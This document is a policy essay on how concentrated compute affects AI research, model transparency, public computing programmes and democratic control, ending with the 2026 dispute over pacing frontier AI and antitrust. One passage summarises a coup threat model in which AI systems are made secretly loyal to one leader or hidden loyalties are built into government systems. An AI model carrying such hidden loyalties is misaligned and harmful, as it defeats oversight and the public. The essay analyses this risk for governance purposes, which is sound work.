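Chen and colleagues then ranked each paper's citations from 0 to 100 against those of other papers on the same topic from the same year. Ten times as much GPU capability was associated with a rank about 3.5 points higher. Adding GPU capability to their statistical model increased the share of variation in rank that it explained by less than half a percentage point. About 15% of papers in the best-equipped fifth were among the most cited 10% for their year and conference, compared with 9% of other papers, so more than 70% of the highly cited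 papers came from teams outside the best-equipped fifth.

Comparing papers on the same topic is a fair way to test whether compute improves a given project. But it misses one advantage of compute, that a well-equipped team can choose a popular topic that others cannot afford to study. The study also covers only published papers, so it leaves out experiments that nobody could afford to run.

Academics also wrote most of the foundation-model papers in the study by Hao and colleagues. The senior author worked in academia on 4,851 papers and at a company on 1,425. These counts include some papers that conferences rejected, but even if every rejected paper came from a university, academics would have written more than 70% of the 5,889 accepted ones.

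Academics were still researching large language models, and they could do so because the typical paper used four GPUs. Most of them were studying and adapting models that companies had trained. Only 13% of the papers were mainly about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, while nearly half were about running finished models. Researchers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models.

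AI researchers do not generally name compute as their main problem. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a survey of more than 400 American AI researchers. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper, later analysed the survey. Of the researchers surveyed, 90% said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said so of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as company researchers on their most demanding projects.

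The survey is good evidence that compute is not the main constraint on AI research in general, but it is weaker evidence on whether a lack of compute shuts researchers out of some work. It took place in 2022, before ChatGPT drew so much of the field towards large models. It also asked people about the projects they had or had considered, and a researcher who moved years ago to a topic that needs less compute may have all she needs for it. The respondents who already used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough in future.

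Testing ideas at scale takes a lot of compute, but how much this limits frontier AI research "is not publicly established", according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

### Who sets the research agenda

Companies fund a fairly small share of the research at academic AI conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) identifies the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the papers' acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profit organisations funded about 51% of papers between 2018 and 2022. The company figures are a minimum, because employees who write papers at work may not acknowledge their employer's funding.

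Papers with company funding received more citations than others, and they tended to cite one another and neglect older work. Gnewuch and Ruas see a risk that a few companies will control which topics researchers study. These citation patterns are consistent with that risk, but they would also appear if companies mainly funded fast-moving areas where most relevant papers are new and come from other companies.

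Gnewuch and Ruas also cite a study of papers in top journals about the ethics and social effects of AI. In 59% of the papers, at least one author had financial ties to a large technology company. These ties are a good reason to fund some of this research from other sources, though they don't prove that the companies influenced the papers' conclusions.

There is some direct evidence that company researchers study a narrower range of topics. A 2020 study by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found that they specialised in methods that need large amounts of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, on health and on AI's effects on society. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that industry's growing role also affects the focus of AI safety research.

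Compute is only one possible cause of this narrowing. Foundation models were the subject of 2% of the papers that the eight conferences accepted in 2022 and 35% in 2024, while most projects still used between one and eight GPUs. If compute were the main cause, academics should have avoided these models. Fashion explains the rush to them better than hardware does. Easy access also helped, since anyone could now download a capable model or pay to query one.

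Companies can influence what academics study more through the models they release than through the grants they give. After Google published its language model BERT in 2018, academics chose their own questions about it, and the study of BERT soon got a name, "BERTology". At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, the number of papers that studied BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues.

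Salaries and data matter as well as compute. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Some went for the pay and others for the compute, but the figures don't show how many went for each reason. The companies with the most compute also tend to have the most data on users, and a grant for chips would not give a university that data.

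Governments also narrow the research agenda when they concentrate grants on a few national priorities. Allen and Taufer point out in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) that professors who need grants for promotion have good reason to study what is fundable. In the 2025 financial year, the NSF awarded about 20% fewer new grants although its budget was steady, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A computer scientist with an unfashionable idea may find public money as hard to get as company money.

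Academics produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Companies' contribution to the year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, although their share of notable models kept growing. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, but that affects academics' papers as well. A likely reason for the fall is that companies now publish less of their best work.

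Academics may be losing knowledge of the most advanced AI systems as well as access to them. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), staff at frontier companies regularly discussed the automation of AI research and took it seriously, while academics tended to be more sceptical. The paper links the difference partly to how close each group is to the leading systems. Company staff may be right because they see unreleased models, or they may be too confident because people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join such companies. Outsiders would need to see the same evidence to judge.

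### What outsiders need in order to check a model

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics are well placed to examine companies' models because they do not profit from them and can publish unwelcome results. They cite a well-known paper on the risks of large language models, which reportedly led to one of its authors losing her job at Google. Companies can observe how their models behave with millions of users, and they have reason to test them because reliable products sell better, but they have less reason to publish what they find.

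More compute would help with some checks and be useless for others.

| Check | What an outsider needs | Would more public compute help? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing answers for bias, mistakes or dangerous advice | permission to query the model, and money for the queries | a little |
| Studying how a model works inside, or whether retraining removes its safeguards | the model's parameters, and enough chips to run it | yes |
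| Finding out how training data or methods change a model's behaviour | enough chips to train several versions | yes, a great deal |
| Checking the training data, unreleased models or records of incidents | access to the company's files and staff | no |

Testing a model's answers can be cheap and effective. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru documented racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition systems without building a competing system. Such tests can show that a model fails for some people, but usually cannot show why.

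Researchers need a model's parameters, or weights, to look inside it. The largest models that developers have described have about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 1,000 gigabytes, so just holding the model requires 13 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The typical academic has four GPUs. The Allen Institute's much smaller model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, takes about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one A100.

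A shared service can give small research groups access to the largest open models. Northeastern University is setting up one such service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, with NSF funding and computing time from NAIRR. Researchers will be able to examine what happens inside a large model as it produces an answer, without buying the chips to run it.

Scarce compute weakens scrutiny most directly when a question can be answered only by training models. For example, to find out whether removing papers on dangerous viruses from the training data makes a model less useful to a terrorist, a researcher has to train one model with the papers and another without them. She probably also has to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because the result for a small model may not hold for a large one.

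Companies often do not let outsiders inspect their models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were available only through an API, which returns a model's answers but not the model. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code and made the code fully open for only four, according to Stanford HAI. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, explains that researchers can do only some kinds of AI research through an API. It adds that academics who collaborate with a company can sometimes use its internal cluster, but cannot always publish the results.

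Older data also suggest that companies release their code less often than universities do. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate, from a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, that purely academic teams released their code about 81% of the time and purely company teams about 49% of the time. The sample is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Why companies have become less open

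The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses its main sources of training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models.

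Part of the fall in scores comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the questions and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got only 14 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* warns readers about the new criteria. Six of the 13 companies had no report of their own, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

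Even so, companies seem to have become more secretive. Six companies that the index scored in both years lost an average of 15.5 points. Mistral, which lost 37 points, and Meta, which lost 29, accounted for most of the drop, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before, which new questions in the index cannot explain. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

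The scores are not evidence that secrecy comes mainly from owning a lot of compute. Mistral and Midjourney have far less compute than Google but scored much lower. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. Spreading compute among a hundred firms might not make AI more open, because firms with many close competitors have good reason to guard their methods.

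Open weights do not guarantee transparency either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their main models, but the three companies averaged only 30 points. An outsider can run the model and study its parameters without learning what data the company used or what problems it found before release. Developers test their models extensively and publish many of the results, but often leave out details others would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can do well on a question simply because it was in the training data.

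### What public compute has achieved

Academics have used public machines to build models that companies might not have built. When Besiroglu and colleagues wrote, the largest model of its kind from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learns patterns in protein sequences. The team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge. The model was valuable to biologists even though its training used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest company model.

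NAIRR has supported similar work. At the University of California San Diego, researchers are developing a model to help doctors plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer, which could help clinics that lack specialists. A Cornell team built KnotGym, a simulated world in which AI systems try to tie and untie knots. They managed simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex. NAIRR's project on the security of coding assistants is the sort of scrutiny that Sastry and colleagues want.

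These examples come from the agency that pays for the programme, and nobody has compared the projects with similar ones that did not get computing time. Some might have gone ahead on other machines. NSF could measure the programme's effect fairly cheaply by holding a lottery when it has more good applications than capacity, then comparing the research of those who got computing time and those who did not a few years later.

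Public compute also tends to reach researchers who already have the most support. From 2014 to 2023, universities in the top American category for research activity accounted for about 71% of the users of NSF's shared national computing systems and about three quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. Smaller universities often lack the staff to apply for time and use it well. Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidising compute without addressing shortages of talent and data could worsen inequality among researchers.

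How much this matters depends on the purpose of the subsidy. If the aim is to scrutinise powerful models, it may be sensible to give large amounts of compute to a few expert teams, wherever they work. Many small grants with technical help would do more to widen participation in AI research. Besiroglu and colleagues would prioritise work that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety research and models for tropical diseases or for languages with few written texts.

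### Chips, open models or guaranteed access

A public budget can support many more projects if researchers start from existing models instead of training new ones. At the average October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour, $10 million buys about 3.6 million chip-hours. One team using all of them at 40% of peak speed could train one model with about 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. If each project instead received four chips for 30 days, the same budget could support more than 1,200 projects that adapt or examine open-weight models. That is more than the number of teams and educators NAIRR supported in its first two and a half years.

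Open weights make public compute much more useful for most research. But researchers cannot count on them, because a company can stop releasing its models at any time. Researchers also cannot download the best closed models, which many people use and which may pose the greatest risks.

One remedy is for public or non-profit groups to train a few fully open models and release their data and code, so that many others can study them. The Allen Institute does this with OLMo. BigScience, an international project with support from a French public computing agency, trained a large multilingual model in 2022. Each model costs far more than a typical academic project, but it lets researchers trace its behaviour back to its training data, which they cannot do with Llama.

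Researchers need guaranteed access to closed models. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend "structured access", in which a company lets approved outsiders study a model under controlled conditions without releasing its parameters. OpenAI and Meta ran such programmes for the earlier large language models GPT-3 and OPT-175B. These programmes need little public money because the company already has the chips and the model. Most of the burden falls on the company, which must provide staff time and accept the risk that someone steals or misuses the model.

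A company that runs a voluntary access programme can choose friendly researchers, exclude the systems it is most worried about, or end the programme after a bad result. Access is dependable only if someone outside the company selects the researchers and the researchers have a right to publish that the company cannot withdraw. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that NAIRR could set common rules for such programmes, and that independent auditors could check developers' claims about safety, security and fairness where academics cannot.

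Some improvements cost almost nothing. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought it would help if developers released smaller versions of their models alongside the large ones. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that conferences set up tracks for research that uses little compute and require authors to report how much compute they used. It argues that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. Reviewers could also stop asking for experiments that only a large company could afford.

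Guaranteeing researchers access to the leading closed models is probably the most cost-effective way to support scrutiny of them, because no realistic amount of public compute would let a university reproduce them. Public compute is more useful for research that requires training models, and for work on health, farming or minority languages, where a useful model may not exist until someone builds it.

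## What private control of compute means for citizens' influence

Studying a model may show that it misleads people or helps criminals, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to change it. The fourth premise in Sastry and colleagues' argument also concerns that power, because the holders of compute decide what AI to build. Spelled out, the democratic argument is:

1. Whoever trains the leading models decides how they behave, when to release them and how fast to build the next ones.
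2. These decisions affect almost everyone, including people who never use the models.
3. The people affected did not elect the decision-makers and cannot remove them.
4. Only a few companies have enough compute to train a leading model.
5. So concentrated compute leaves citizens with less say over something that matters to them.

Developers write documents called model specifications or constitutions and train their models to follow them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that these documents combine fixed rules, such as a ban on serious help with biological weapons, with guidance on good character for cases that no rule covers. When millions of people ask the same model about abortion or a disputed election, the tone of the answers depends partly on what one company's staff wrote in its specification.

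The third step is true of most companies. Toyota's shareholders, not the general public, elect its board, but few people see that as a failure of democracy, because legislatures set safety standards for cars, courts award damages and buyers can choose another make. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that laws and customers control AI developers less well than they control carmakers, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

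### Why concentration might be a political problem

Pieter Verdegem, a media scholar, argues in *Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022) that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes a society's economic and social structures as electricity did, and that its ownership should therefore concern everybody. He traces the power of the largest technology companies to their control of data, skilled staff and compute. He proposes a commons instead, a resource that a community governs together and whose benefits it shares. This would also give the public more say in what AI is for.

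A commons suits data and trained models better than it suits chips. Only one group can use a chip at a time, so a compute commons would need quotas, and whoever set them would have some of the power Verdegem wants to share out. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had managed shared pastures and irrigation canals for centuries, so the problem has solutions. But the communities she studied were mostly small, and their members could watch one another.

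*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) starts from EU human-rights law and argues that market power can turn into "private governance", in which a company's contracts and technical choices set conditions that matter to society but that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Marciniak sees the greatest risk when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed.

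Someone who uses an AI assistant at home can usually switch to another, but a job applicant can't choose the AI system an employer uses to screen her, and the employer may be unable to explain why it rejected her. This would be true even if the employer had many suppliers to choose from. Concentration makes her position worse when many employers use the same model. Suppose each system wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and a good applicant applies to five employers. If their systems make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in ten.

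Marciniak accepts that concentration does not in itself violate rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but not every private business decision can be challenged under it. Protection has to come from ordinary laws on data, competition, work and AI. His article reviews other people's research and does not measure the harm concentration has done, so it is better evidence of how harm could happen than of how much has occurred.

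A much more extreme danger is that a few people could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers future systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. A person who stages a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If developers made AI systems loyal to one leader, those systems could do much of the soldiers' and officials' work without refusing. Someone could also hide such a loyalty in systems that a government then adopts, or a small group could keep the most dangerous capabilities to itself.

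Compute affects the last of these routes because a group can run only as many copies of a model as its chips allow. When five developers are fairly close together, as they were at the end of 2025, someone at one of them who tried to seize power would face others with similar systems. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish concentration within a project from concentration between projects. If one person at a leading developer can use its best model without colleagues noticing, having four competitors is less reassuring. *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of the same work, lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Moving compute from companies to governments could therefore reduce the danger from the first group while increasing it from the other two.

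### One company, a hundred companies and a state cluster

Three imagined countries illustrate the difference between ownership and accountability. In the first, one private company owns all the compute, but parliament has passed strict AI laws, and an agency can inspect the company and stop a training run. In the second, a hundred private companies of equal size own the compute, and no law restricts them. In the third, the state owns a single cluster, and the officials who run it answer to no parliament.

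| | One regulated company | A hundred unregulated companies | One unsupervised state cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration index, by owner | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ownership | private | private | public |
| Can an unhappy user go elsewhere? | no | yes | no |
| Do elected representatives set the rules? | yes | no | no |

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that performs badly. People can leave it, which he called exit, or complain, vote and campaign to change it, which he called voice. Where a hundred companies compete, customers can exit by switching between them. But exit favours customers who spend more, and it doesn't help someone whose hospital has been paralysed by a criminal using a model she never chose. Citizens of the first country can't switch providers, but they can elect a parliament that changes the rules. Citizens of the third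 can do neither, although the public nominally owns every chip.

The country with one regulated company does best by the standard of the democratic argument, even though its concentration index is as high as possible. The five-step version of the argument is therefore flawed, because citizens' loss of say does not follow from concentration alone.

A better version of the argument concerns how long accountability lasts. The agency in the first country depends on one company for nearly everything it knows about AI, and a government that relies on that company's models will hesitate to stop a training run. If the company threatens to withdraw a service, ministers have no other supplier. A hundred companies would find it harder to resist a new law, because the government could do without any one of them. Concentration can thus weaken the institutions that are supposed to control it. This is a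 political claim that can be tested against evidence.

### Voting control at Anthropic

Even shareholders in an AI developer may have little influence over it. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the voting arrangements in Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own company.

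A shareholder with 50.1% of the votes has more than 50.1% of the power. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often each voter's support is decisive across all the combinations of voters that could win. If votes are split 40, 30 and 30, any two voters can win together, so all three have equal power. If one voter has 50.1%, it can win alone and no combination can win without it, so its index is 100% and everyone else's is zero, even if one investor holds all the remaining votes.

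The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing the deciding vote. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days, so three people could eventually hold the deciding vote. The trust's power over the board has no end date, though the company can amend it.

These arrangements limit investors' ability to demand faster releases or higher profits, which may well benefit the public, but the public does not choose the trustees or the founders. Other developers concentrate votes in different ways. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors. These voting rules do not result directly from owning compute, since a company with ten chips could have the same ones, but they matter to people outside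 a company when it controls a large amount of compute.

### Lobbying and election spending

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why an industry with a few large firms can lobby more easily. Suppose a proposed law would cost AI companies $2 billion, and a $20 million campaign would reduce its chance of passing by ten percentage points. The campaign is worth $200 million to the industry. A company with a fifth of the industry gains $40 million, so it will pay for the whole campaign itself. A company with 1% gains only $2 million and has reason to wait for others to pay. Small firms can still organise through trade associations, as American car dealers do very effectively, but it takes more work.

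AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million that year. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

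This money is small next to the companies' compute budgets. At October 2026 prices, $100 million rents about 4,200 H100s for a year, whereas OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A rich investor who owns no chips can spend as much on elections. If AI wealth distorts politics, limits on campaign spending would address that more directly than changing the distribution of compute.

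The technology industry has had mixed success in influencing AI laws. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, but signed a weaker one, SB 53, a year later. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had wanted national rules to override the states'. In the November 2026 elections, governors who had promised tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh (2026) in the investor newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0*. Voters evidently still have considerable influence over data centres, which they can see and which may raise their electricity bills, but their influence over how a company trains a model is harder to demonstrate.

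### Governments that depend on private models

Governments are now large customers of the companies they regulate. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI agreed to supply its models instead.

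A contract dispute was a poor way to decide whether the army should have such weapons, because neither Anthropic's executives nor the department's officials needed a vote in Congress. This is so even though people who oppose the weapons may be glad that a company refused. Anthropic's refusal was also less effective because there were several suppliers. More competition frees a government from any one company's terms, and whether citizens gain from that depends on how well they control the government.

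The government can also act abruptly against developers. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. The state therefore has some power over private owners of compute. Whether citizens had any say in how it was used depends on whether officials acted under published rules and whether a court could review the decision.

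The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legislators could examine the "character" of AI systems in the executive branch, much as the US Senate questions nominees for high office. That would give elected representatives some influence over models whose guiding documents a private company wrote. Hearings would work less well for models than for nominees, though, because developers update their models every few months.

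### Regulating a few large owners

Concentration can make public control easier. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one place, and officials can count chips far more easily than they can assess an algorithm. The paper also argues that control is easier because "a small number of actors" design and make the chips. Having few developers helps in a similar way. If each developer needs ten resident inspectors, five developers need 50 and a hundred need 1,000, and few people have the necessary skills.

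The more companies join a voluntary agreement, the more likely it also becomes that at least one will break it. If each company has an independent 95% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is about 77% with five companies (0.95⁵) and about 0.6% with a hundred (0.95¹⁰⁰).

Lawmakers can regulate companies of any size, and they can write laws that target the largest. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. However, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A law is therefore weak evidence that citizens have real control, unless its penalties are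 large enough to change what a company does.

Stronger controls are also dangerous, because a government that can switch off a reckless developer's chips can do the same to a newspaper or an opposition party. Sastry and colleagues warn that careless controls on compute could centralise power and expose private or commercial information. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls periodically and attaching legal safeguards to each one. They also discuss multiparty control, in which a risky training run can start only if several parties approve, such as the developer, a cloud company and a regulator. This prevents any one of them from starting the run alone, but it also lets any one of them block it, so the system needs an appeals process.

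### The dispute over pacing AI development

A public dispute in the autumn of 2026 raised the question of who decides how fast AI advances. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's xAI had publicly agreed by that night, Parekh reports, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. The few men who control most of frontier AI had taken positions on a matter that affects everyone, and no legislature had voted on it.

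On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

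According to Parekh, developers would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, well before they sell it. A government agency, or private testers it licenses, would check for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In September he also suggested limiting compute for research into new capabilities, but he now prefers to stop models that reach a certain capability level without matching safeguards. This would avoid directly limiting the chips of compute owners, but would give the government something close to the power to license training.

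Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states go further in most areas. Anthropic had accepted in an earlier set of proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that federal law should override state law, but only on the specific safety matters it covers.

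#### Two weeks or three months

Anthropic CEO Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference between the two periods to pressure from investors and competitors.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer produces a new frontier model every 120 days and stops all work on the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days and slows progress by about 10%. A wait of 60 to 90 days slows it by 33% to 43%. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with older models. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models,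 found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Under the assumptions above, the wait would have to last 120 days, as long as the cycle, to cancel a doubling in speed.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be entirely sensible, but one company decided on it and can reverse it, and the people it is meant to protect have no power to require it.

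#### The antitrust exemption

If one developer slows down alone, it may lose customers to the others, so the developers would like to slow down together. But an agreement not to improve a product too quickly could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September for making such an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the coordination. Their evidence consists of public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with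 Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs claim that paying subscribers could lose out, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (ABC15 Arizona, 2026). They do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

A sincere concern for safety may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow training. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a private group could not overrule it because it thought competition harmful. An AI slowdown differs in some ways, since the companies could argue that they are cooperating on safety tests and that any delay follows from the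 results, but an agreed date for resuming training would be much harder to defend.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that lawyers disagree about whether the companies need special protection, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. For example, companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. They can also lobby together for a law, even one that hurts their competitors, because American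 courts protect joint appeals to the government.

If AI developers persuade Congress to set a pace for development, voters can later elect a Congress that repeals it, but only the developers can change a pace they agree on privately. A broad antitrust exemption would remove one of the few existing legal checks on the companies without replacing it with a public one. A narrow exemption for sharing test results and security warnings, with an official present and an expiry date, would give up much less of that check.

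#### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to serve themselves at the public's expense. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Dario Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to entrusting him with so much power. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares.

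The proposals are a better guide than Amodei's motives. A power to block training would restrict the most capable developers first, and a company six months behind could use the delay to catch up. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable in court even if they follow the rules, which someone seeking protection would be unlikely to request. But regulation has fixed costs that fall hardest on small developers. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a developer with revenue of $500 million would pay 10%. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but a small company may also build a dangerous model.

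Capture is therefore a stronger objection to the antitrust exemption than to the proposed law. Much would still depend on the details, especially who appoints the evaluators and whether they can later work for the companies they inspect.

The alternative so far has been voluntary. Six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's plan, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people and says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Parekh points out that OpenAI named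 no government role and no means of enforcement.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. It will need the signature of a president whose administration has tried to curtail state AI laws. Until such a bill passes, a developer in the United States can change its own limits on how fast it develops AI without asking anyone outside the company.
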